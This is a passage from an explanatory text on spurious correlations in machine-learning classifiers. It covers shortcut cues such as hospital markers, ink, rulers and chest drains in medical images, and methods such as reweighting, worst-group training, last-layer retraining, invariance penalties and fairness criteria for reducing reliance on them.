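Medical images often show things besides the patient's body, such as metal markers, ink, rulers and tubes, and these can be correlated with a diagnosis as snow is with wolves. Researchers have found classifiers that relied on them in X-rays of pneumonia, COVID-19 and collapsed lungs, and in close-up photographs of moles. These correlations arose in different ways, which affects how a developer can detect and correct the fault.

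### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

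The researchers trained one network on NIH's images, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a network scores an image with pneumonia higher than one without it.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
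| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On the pooled test, the network trained on both hospitals did much better than the other two, but at each hospital it was about as good as the network trained only there. Its advantage came from pairs of patients at different hospitals, which make up about three-quarters of the pairs in the pooled test. It could get most of these right by giving higher scores to Mount Sinai's images.

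A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has

AUC = ½ + ½ × (M₁ − M₀)

where M₁ is Mount Sinai's share of the images with pneumonia and M₀ is its share of the images without it. In the two collections together, these shares are 91 and 20 per cent, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. On the test images, Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right were especially informative, but covering them would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95 per cent certainty.

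This doesn't prove that the pneumonia detectors used the hospital, so the researchers also varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5 per cent in every sample but changed how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
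|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the networks did at the same hospitals, which is strong evidence that they used the hospital to make their predictions. The decline in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana. Its fall from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore mainly shows that the pooled test overestimated its ability.

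Part of the link between hospital and label came from selection. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. With T = 1 for the images that enter the collection, the graph is

lungs ← pneumonia → T ← hospital → markers

The hospital also affected the label directly. Mount Sinai's labelling software counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. That adds an arrow from the hospital to the label, so the hospital is a common cause of the markers and the label. In Jones and Glocker's terms, the data had both a prevalence disparity and an annotation disparity.

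Using images from a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was more common in the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand.

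### COVID-19 detectors that relied on the source

Early in the pandemic, developers had many old chest X-rays without COVID-19 and few with it, so they combined collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their first dataset combined 112,120 NIH images, none showing COVID-19, and 408 images from scientific publications and websites, most showing it. The second, from the Valencia region of Spain, combined 96,270 images without COVID-19 from one collection and 1,596 with it from another.

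The network trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset but only 0.76 on the second, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. When DeGrave and colleagues trained on the second dataset and tested on the first, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70, so taking all the images from one region had not prevented the problem.

The graph is

lungs ← COVID-19 → T ← source → markers

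where T now stands for the developers' decision to take positive and negative cases from different places. This is the same kind of selection as in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky and wolf photographs.

DeGrave and colleagues tested several other possible causes of the lower score elsewhere. Simpler networks did not close the gap. The definition of a positive case also differed. Published X-rays tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. The researchers therefore retrained the network on the Spanish images, counting as positive only cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. The AUC still fell from 0.973 to 0.74.

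They then edited individual images. In an X-ray without COVID-19, they replaced the left-or-right marker with one from a positive image. The network's log-odds for COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to 50 per cent. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. In a second pair of images, an explanation method had not highlighted the markers, and swapping them made no significant difference. The network's reliance on the markers therefore varied between images, and a few edited examples can't show how common it was.

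DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The networks lost about half their performance when tested on the other dataset, and some of the rest may have come from cues that were useful in both datasets. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either one. The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't measure how much these shared cues contributed. Differences in image processing could also have lowered the scores of a network that looked only at the lungs.

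*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images differ in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 collection. It finds no such differences in three collections curated by medical professionals, though these could still contain other cues, such as markers.

### Skin-cancer classifiers misled by ink and rulers

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how such ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed, with and without ink, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

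| Images | Melanomas recognised | Harmless moles called melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

This is as close as a medical study can easily come to photographing the same animal with and without snow. The first two rows are meant to differ only in the ink, so it is hard to explain the 41 extra false alarms any other way. Cropping also removed the surrounding skin and anything else near the mole, which may be why the cropped images gave fewer false alarms than the images without ink.

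The fault barely showed in the AUC, which fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. The ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, so their ranking changed little. But a clinic uses a fixed threshold, and the ink pushed the scores of many harmless moles above it.

Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, tested a commercial network on images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with rulers from six manufacturers added digitally. Without a ruler, the network called 13 of the harmless moles melanomas. With four of the rulers, it called between 60 and all 107 of them melanomas. The other two rulers caused no significant increase. With one ruler, the AUC fell to 0.520, which is close to guessing.

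The ink study suggests that ink was more common in the melanoma images used for training, but it does not report a count. If doctors mark the moles that look suspicious, the graph is

melanoma → appearance of the mole → doctor's suspicion → ink

The ink is then a consequence of features that the classifier ought to use.

### Collapsed-lung detectors that found the treatment

A lung can collapse when air gets between it and the chest wall, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, then checked every collapsed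 lung in the test set and found a drain in 80 per cent of them.

| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC of 0.87 hides the weaker result for untreated patients. These patients most need the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. When a program could help discover the condition, nobody has inserted a drain yet.

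The comparison alone doesn't prove that the drain caused the difference, since collapsed lungs without drains may also be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that classifiers of collapsed lungs performed differently on men and women, and that drains were not equally common in the two groups. When the researchers balanced the test images by the presence of a drain, the difference between the sexes was no longer statistically significant, and they concluded that the drain caused a large part of that difference. An apparent bias involving a protected attribute can therefore come from another nuisance variable.

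The drain's graph is

collapsed lung → diagnosis → drain

The image shows both the lung and the drain. Unlike the hospital's markers, the drain is a consequence of the disease, and the link between them doesn't depend on how somebody assembled the dataset.

### Different graphs, different corrections

Among these faults, only the COVID-19 detectors' reliance on the source needed outside data to show up as a loss of accuracy, though editing the markers also gave evidence of it. The pneumonia detector's fault was visible in its own test set once the researchers scored each hospital separately. Researchers found the skin-cancer classifiers' fault by photographing or editing the same moles, and the collapsed-lung detector's fault by grouping the test cases by treatment.

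Tests on data from other hospitals might have made the collapsed-lung detector seem reliable. Doctors there also insert chest drains, so a classifier that detects drains can keep its accuracy. Zech and colleagues warn that models relying on common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

If selection links the hospital to the disease, a developer can weaken the link by balancing disease rates across hospitals. In Zech and colleagues' balanced sample, the network did about equally well at its own hospitals and in Indiana. To address the arrow from the hospital to the label, the developer needs instead to label all the images by the same standard.

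Balancing is impossible if each source supplies only one label, as in the Valencian data. The fairness criteria don't help either, because every classifier meets equalised odds when each label has only one source, and statistical parity would require equal predictions for sick and healthy patients. DeGrave and colleagues point out that methods designed to hide the source from a network fail for the same reason. They propose that every institution contribute both positive and negative cases, as reported in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

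None of this would break the link between a collapsed lung and a drain. If the program is supposed to find untreated cases, the training and test images should come from before treatment. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some NIH images taken after treatment still have a positive label, which makes this harder.

Equalised odds would be the wrong target for the ink. Among harmless moles, doctors are more likely to mark the ones that look suspicious. A classifier that judged only the mole would therefore raise more false alarms on marked moles than on unmarked ones, and would fail the criterion. The ink is a nuisance variable that developers and clinics can control directly, and both skin studies recommend keeping ink or rulers out of the images that a network analyses.

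### Do large pre-trained models still use such cues?

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, and adapt it to particular tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes a test of 20 such models on 99,392 small images of tissue from 34 medical centres. Several models grouped the images more strongly by centre than by biological type. When the researchers deliberately correlated the centre with the label, models with greater access to technical cues tended to make more errors in the final task.

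That second experiment matters because, as the review stresses, recovering the hospital from a model's internal representation does not prove that the model's predictions depend on it. Zech and colleagues also needed evidence that the hospital affected predictions, beyond evidence that it could be recognised, and their five samples helped to provide it.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a test in which a model that accepts both images and text had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the main concepts behind its answers was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The paper calls this an obvious shortcut, because the wires show that a doctor already suspected illness. This case is less clear than that of the chest drain, since a radiologist might reasonably describe an X-ray with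 a pacemaker as abnormal.

*RoentMod* (2025) introduces a program that edits real chest X-rays, so that researchers can change one finding and see how a classifier responds. Its results indicate that leading classifiers trained to detect many diseases at once may use shortcuts. The paper proposes that such training can itself create shortcuts, because a model may learn to treat real signs of one disease as evidence of another that often accompanies it.

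Some hidden weaknesses don't come from such a cue. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that recent models can do well on average and still fail on particular diagnoses. To check whether faulty labels were responsible, the researchers repeated their main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung. They also gave every demographic group the same mix of diagnoses and labels, because a difference in the mix can be mistaken for a difference in how well the model performs on each group.

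### Lower accuracy or harm to patients?

The studies of pneumonia, COVID-19, moles and collapsed lungs measured accuracy on images and did not follow patients afterwards. They document errors and mention harm only as a possibility.

Those errors could reach patients only if hospitals used the programs in clinical care. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave says it is safe to assume that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. Several hospitals did install at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for treatment or only for research. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review one year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models for medical images. The paper names shortcut learning as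 a major reason.

The skin-cancer networks were already on the market, so their mistakes were more likely to affect patients. A doctor who followed the network's answers on marked moles would have treated 58 of 107 harmless moles as suspected melanomas, which could have led to unnecessary surgery. For collapsed lungs, the danger is a missed diagnosis, because a hospital could trust a program based on its overall AUC of 0.87 when it does much worse on untreated patients. Finding out whether such mistakes have injured anyone would require incident reports or studies that follow patients whose doctors used the programs.

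## Can the nuisance variable's influence be removed, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce a nuisance variable's influence when they select the training examples, during training, or afterwards. Each approach usually lowers accuracy on data that share the original bias. In the worked example, a classifier that relies on the snow gets 95 per cent of the collection right, while one that relies on the animal gets 90 per cent but keeps that accuracy when the association between snow and wolves changes.

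### Balancing the data

The simplest method is to make S and Y independent in the training set. In the snow collection, a developer can keep only 50 photographs of each combination of species and background (subsampling) or count each photograph of a rare combination 19 times as heavily as the others (reweighting). Either way, snow becomes equally common behind both species, and its contribution to the log-odds falls from ln 19 to zero.

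Subsampling discards 1,800 of the 2,000 photographs. Reweighting keeps them all, but the 2020 experiments on overparameterised models showed that it does little for a large network that already fits every example.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured how balancing the backgrounds affects accuracy. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto water or land. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 per cent when the background always matched the bird, 73.8 per cent when it matched 95 per cent of the time, and 91.9 per cent when it matched half the time. They could balance the backgrounds without discarding pictures because they could paste the birds again for each version. The standard training set has only 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 pictures, so subsampling it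 to equal groups would leave 224. Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that carefully tuned subsampling and reweighting can compete with more complicated methods.

Balancing changes how often each combination of S and Y occurs, but not what the examples in each one look like or whether their labels are right, so it can't correct a presentation disparity. The two clinics that scanned patients at different stages of a disease already had equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so balancing would have changed nothing.

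### Training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rare group hardly affects it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

Here θ stands for the network's coefficients, and each group g is a combination of label and nuisance value. During training, the procedure shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss. It requires the value of S for every training example, but not for the cases the classifier is later used on.

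The method failed at first because a large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, so no group is worse than the others and the method has nothing to correct. It worked once the researchers kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for instance by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new examples for the birds, hair colour in celebrity photographs (with sex as S), and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (with negation words as S).

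| Training | Birds | Hair colour | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, to the end | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Worst group, to the end | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Worst group, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Stopping early made ordinary training much worse on the two image tasks, which fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that a network learns the cue first. A strong penalty on large coefficients could replace early stopping for images, but not for text.

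Sagawa and colleagues report that their method lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with ordinary training that also stopped early. Against ordinary training run to the end, which a developer would otherwise use, average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 93.2 per cent for the birds and from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent for hair colour.

Small groups remain a problem because a network can fit a few dozen examples without learning anything general from them. In one of the bird networks, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also propose giving small groups more priority by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that the developer chooses.

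### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network is a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers compute. A network that relies on backgrounds may still have learned to recognise the birds, but give the background too much weight in that sum. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on the network whose training pictures always had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4 per cent to about 94 per cent when they showed it the birds on plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5 per cent.

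Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, leaves the earlier layers alone:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of new examples with equal numbers from every group.
3. Run them through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
4. Fit a new last layer, which is a logistic regression, to these features.

The developer needs S only for the small set, and the fitting takes minutes. The method worked much better with new examples than with examples from the original training set, perhaps because the network had already memorised its exceptions. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) applied the method to the features of CLIP, the model trained on images and captions. Worst-group accuracy on the birds was 61.6 per cent with an ordinary last layer and 91.3 per cent with one fitted to balanced data.

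The method can't recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested it on Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a vehicle, where networks had ignored the vehicle. If the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the vehicle accurately. If the digit always matched, the vehicle was much harder to recover, although clothing in the same position could still be recognised. Even a few exceptions in the original training data can therefore make a feature much easier to recover.

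Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy on medical images but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Penalising dependence on S

A developer can also write the fairness criterion into the loss. Veitch and colleagues do this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are the same. It compares how similar predictions are within each group with how similar they are across groups. If S and Y can each be 0 or 1, the two penalties are

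marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1) )

conditional penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | S = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | S = 1, Y = 1) )

The marginal penalty enforces parity and the conditional penalty enforces equalised odds. Training then minimises

cross-entropy + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. By the theorem on invariant predictions, the conditional penalty suits data in which the label causes the features, and the marginal penalty suits data in which the features cause the label and a common cause links the label to S. For the wolves, the wrong choice would punish the right classifier. The animal rule fails parity but meets equalised odds, so its marginal penalty is large and its conditional penalty is zero.

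Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties with BERT, a language model, on Amazon reviews of clothing. In the first experiment, they added an artificial cue by replacing "the" and "a" with marked versions such as "thexxxxx" in some reviews. The label was the review's score, which influences what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the features. In training, the cue and the score agreed in 30 per cent of the reviews. They then switched the cue in each test review and counted how often the predicted label changed. The conditional penalty reduced this to 1.4 per cent of the reviews, and the marginal penalty to 2.8 per cent. A strong marginal penalty could also make predictions stable, but accuracy was then very low.

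The second experiment used the tone of real reviews as S, with the number of stars as a stand-in. One task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, where the features cause the label, as in the earlier example of helpful reviews. The other was to predict whether the product had the tag "Clothing", where the label causes the features because the product shapes the text. To test the models, the researchers replaced positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these changes in both tasks. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

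The matching penalty also helped when the association between tone and label changed. Without a penalty, accuracy on the helpfulness task fell below chance when tone and label agreed in 80 per cent of the test reviews instead of 30. Models with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy but were somewhat less accurate on reviews like those in training. The text was real, but Veitch and colleagues set the strength of the association by choosing reviews or adjusting the threshold for "helpful". On the task of comparing sentences, where annotators wrote text to fit a given label, the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy but the marginal one did not. Too strong a conditional penalty produced a useless model, which satisfied equalised odds by giving the same answer every time.

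Other measures of distance can replace the MMD. Risser, Vincenot and Loubes (2019), in *Tackling Algorithmic Bias in Neural-Network Classifiers using Wasserstein-2 Regularization*, sort the scores within each group and compare the lowest with the lowest, the median with the median, and so on:

W² = ∫₀¹ (Q₀(τ) − Q₁(τ))² dτ

where Qₛ(τ) is the score below which a share τ of group s falls. On US census data, this penalty raised the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions from 0.37 to 0.68, while accuracy fell from 82 to 78 per cent. A version for logistic regression brought the ratio to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 84 to 65 per cent. Only about 24 per cent of the people earned enough to count as positive, so a program that labelled nobody a high earner would have been right more often.

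The same penalty did little harm when the training labels were wrong and the network was tested on correct ones. Risser and colleagues turned half of a set of handwritten digits upside down, mislabelled 65 per cent of the upside-down sevens in the training set, and trained a network to recognise digits of 5 or more. On correctly labelled test pictures, the penalty raised the share of these high digits that the network recognised from 83 to 91 per cent for upside-down digits and lowered it from 96 to 93 per cent for upright ones. Anthis and Veitch recommend parity when labels are wrong in this way.

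### Why removing S usually lowers the test score

Fair representation learning is meant to remove S from R, the network's internal representation of the image. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict S from R, and the first network is trained to make that prediction fail. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that this can't remove anything without losing something if the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

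The proof again divides the image into X_D (signs of disease) and X_S (signs of the group). Suppose first that the method removes information about S. Then ordinary training must have put that information into the representation, which it does only if X_S helps predict the label in the training data beyond what X_D shows.

Now suppose that the method loses nothing. The amount that the whole image tells us about the label, called mutual information and written I, has two parts:

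I(Y; X_D, X_S) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_S | X_D)

A representation without S can use only X_D, so it can't contain more than the first part. It loses nothing only if the second part is zero in the test data, meaning that X_S adds nothing there. But if the training and test distributions are the same, an X_S that is useful in training is also useful in testing.

The five points lost in the snow example are a small instance of this. The theorem also explains why many comparisons on ordinary test sets have found no consistent benefit from these methods. A lower score on such a test set doesn't show that the method failed, because using the bias that the developer wanted to remove raises the score.

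The proof assumes that ordinary training ignores features that add nothing to the prediction, but real networks sometimes rely on such features. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, the classifier relied on a cue even though another number gave the label exactly, so making it use that number would have improved even the ordinary test score. Jones and colleagues accept that removing S might help when a model has learned too little from its data, but they doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

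### The benefit depends on how visible S is

The theorem no longer rules out a benefit if the bias will be absent in use, so Jones and colleagues looked for one. They used eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute, and introduced one kind of bias at a time into one group's training images. They blurred half of the group's images of sick patients to create a presentation disparity, deleted half to create a prevalence disparity, or relabelled half as healthy to create an annotation disparity. They then compared ordinary training with fair representation learning on unaltered test images, using 660 training runs.

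Removing S helped the affected group when the bias was a presentation disparity and the images showed the group clearly. It helped little with the other two kinds of bias. Across all three kinds, the gain over ordinary training was larger when a classifier could recognise the group more easily. When the group was hard to recognise, removing S substantially lowered accuracy for both groups.

Jones and colleagues suggest that S is easier to separate from the signs of disease when it is clearly visible. If S is faint, the features that reveal it may also reveal the disease, and the method would remove both. Removing S also helps more when it is visible, because ordinary training then does more damage, as Jones and Glocker found with false labels. A patient's sex is easier to see in chest X-rays than in photographs of the back of the eye, so chest X-rays are better candidates for removing it.

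The choice of criterion doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because a version that enforced equalised odds instead of parity showed the same trends. It is less clear why removing S did so little for wrong labels here when it worked for Risser and colleagues' digits. In the digits, S was unrelated to the true label by design, as parity assumes, but real groups of patients may differ in how often they are sick.

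### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation requires no record of S. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as countries or hospitals, and looks for a rule that is the best possible in each of them at once. The usual version minimises

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The sum runs over the environments, Φ is the classifier's score and Rₑ is its average loss in environment e. The slope shows whether the loss in that environment would fall if all scores were made slightly larger or smaller. Snow is worth 2.9 in log-odds in the first country and 0.85 in the second, so a classifier that counts it as 2.9 everywhere is overconfident in the second. Shrinking its scores would reduce the loss there, so its penalty is above zero. A classifier that uses only the animal has the right confidence in both countries, so its penalty is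 zero.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested the method on book reviews, news articles and descriptions of films. In each dataset, they tested cues that were associated with the label because the label caused the cue, because the two had a common cause, or because of selection. The strength of the association differed between two training environments. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data and raised it by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the association was reversed. The gain appeared in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, so the developer does not need to know how S became associated with Y to use the method.

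The method requires the association to vary between environments. If both environments had the same association, the penalty could not detect the cue, although even a small difference helped. A complete reversal is also the test most likely to favour the method. Grunenwald and colleagues report that earlier studies found little or no advantage when the environments were existing divisions of the data, such as genres of text. They also trained only a single layer on top of a fixed language model, and larger trainable networks may satisfy the penalty while still using the cue.

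In another test, they added actors' names to film reviews so that one name usually appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4 to 67.1 per cent when the name was misleading, but lowered it from 75.9 to 71.6 per cent when there was no name.

### Putting every object on random backgrounds

When the nuisance variable is the background, a developer can vary it artificially. Zaazou and Thomas use the fact that models like CLIP represent a picture as a list of numbers that is roughly the sum of a list for the object and a list for the background. They paste each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting lists. The backgrounds contribute about the same to every object's average, so they no longer help to tell objects apart. In a second stage, Zaazou and Thomas train the model to produce this average for the object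 whatever is behind it.

The result was compared with a control model trained on the same pasted pictures in the ordinary way, with labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for CLIP.

| Method | Background matches 95% of the time | Background always matches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary last layer | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Last layer fitted to balanced data | 91.3% | no balanced data |
| Control with the same pasted pictures | 82.7% | 71.4% |
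| Background-invariant training | 92.1% | 91.8% |

The control shows that most of the improvement in the last column comes from seeing birds on random backgrounds, and about 20 points come from the new training method. Part of the success may also be due to a close match between training and test data, since Waterbirds consists of pasted birds, and Zaazou and Thomas took their birds and backgrounds from the same two collections that its makers used. But the method also improved worst-group accuracy on real photographs, by more than 10 points for two pairs of similar birds and by 30 points for cars and trucks, even though none of the pasted objects were trucks.

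Fifty cut-outs were nearly enough, provided each appeared on many backgrounds. With rough rectangles instead of outlines, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 82.5 per cent. The resulting model is worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if someone wants to use it for that. The method can't help where the cue is part of the object, as a person's sex is in a portrait.

### What the developer has to know

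None of these corrections requires S for the cases that the finished classifier will meet. They differ in what the developer must know beforehand.

| Method | S in the training data | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or reweighting | Every example | Examples of every combination of S and Y |
| Training on the worst group | Every example | The same, and a network that doesn't fit everything |
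| Retraining the last layer | A small balanced set | Earlier layers that have learned the right feature |
| Marginal or conditional penalty | Every example, or a stand-in for S | The right causal graph |
| Removing S from the representation | Every example | A bias that will be absent in use |
| Invariant risk minimisation | None | Environments in which the association differs |
| Random backgrounds | None | Cut-out objects, and a nuisance variable that is separate from them |

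Some methods guess the groups. "Just train twice", for instance, trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong, assuming that these are mostly huskies in snow and wolves without it. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that developers tune such methods on a separate set with many examples of the rare groups. Somebody has to know S for at least a few examples to build that set and measure worst-group accuracy on it.

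### When the spurious cue predicts better

A cue that doesn't cause the label may still carry information that nothing else in the data provides. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study this for outcomes that have an unobserved cause. They mention laboratory measurements, which can stand in for a state of the body that nobody sees directly. In their main example, the outcome has an observed cause V and an unobserved cause U, and the measurement P depends on both:

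Y = U + V + noise, P = U − V + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. P doesn't influence Y, so a developer who uses only causes of Y would predict it from V alone. But P and V together give an estimate of U, and the best prediction of Y from both is 1.5 V + 0.5 P. The table shows each predictor's average squared error, calculated from these equations.

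| Situation | V alone | V and P |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| The average of U rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| P becomes noisier (extra variance of 4) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If the prediction doesn't use the measurement, it is much less robust when U changes. Using the measurement does harm only when its link to U weakens, for instance because a laboratory starts using worse equipment. Similarly, snow behind a blurred animal remains useful as long as the link between snow and species holds.

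Zuo and Wang's program therefore makes the choice separately for each environment. It learns from many environments when a cue is reliable, then chooses whether to use the cue in a new environment based on features of the unlabelled data there, such as how widely P varies. They tested it by predicting hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, with each day as an environment. Its squared error was 33.8, compared with 35.1 for a fixed rule that used all the weather data. A method that kept only relationships that were stable across all days found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible program, which adjusted every coefficient to the day, had the lowest error, 30.4. For incomes in different US states, the adaptive choice improved on the fixed rule by less than half a per cent.

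Unlabelled data can't always settle the choice. Extra variation in U and extra noise in P both make P vary more, and in this example they produce the same distribution of V and P. The measurement has become more informative about Y in the first case and less informative in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs some labels from the new environment or knowledge of what has changed there.

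## Can a person's sex or race be treated like snow in a photograph?

A method that stops a classifier from relying on snow can also be tried on loans or job applications, because the mathematics is the same for snow and for a trait of a person. But some assumptions that are harmless for snow are doubtful for sex and race.

### Where the comparison works

The two problems are most alike when a trait affects which cases enter the data. The Dutch tax administration once used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefits to audit. As *How to be fair?* recounts, the system falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud and affected people without Dutch nationality most. The training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens reported foreigners more readily than Dutch people for the same behavior, then fraud and nationality both affected which cases entered the data, just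 as species and snow both affected which photographs the picture editor chose. A model that learned the resulting association between nationality and fraud would be unfair to foreigners and also worse at finding fraud.

Developers often say they must trade fairness against accuracy. *How to be fair?* calls this trade-off false, because developers usually measure both on the biased data. In their experiment with income records, Anthis and Veitch also measured accuracy on unbiased data. In the table, the ordinary program uses S like any other feature, and the fair program is Anthis and Veitch's weighted average over both values of S.

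| Bias added to the training data | Biased data: ordinary / fair | Unbiased data: ordinary / fair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 82.8% / 77.0% | 80.3% / 82.0% |
| Selection on the label | 87.7% / 86.1% | 85.7% / 86.6% |
| Selection on the features | 86.6% / 86.6% | 87.0% / 87.0% |

When the training data had been selected by label, the fair program scored worse than the ordinary program on the biased data but better on the unbiased data, where it did as well as a program trained on unbiased data. When only one group's labels were wrong, the fair program also beat the ordinary program, but it did worse than a program trained on correct labels, which scored 86.7 per cent. The fair program still gave weight to the rule it had learned from the wrong labels.

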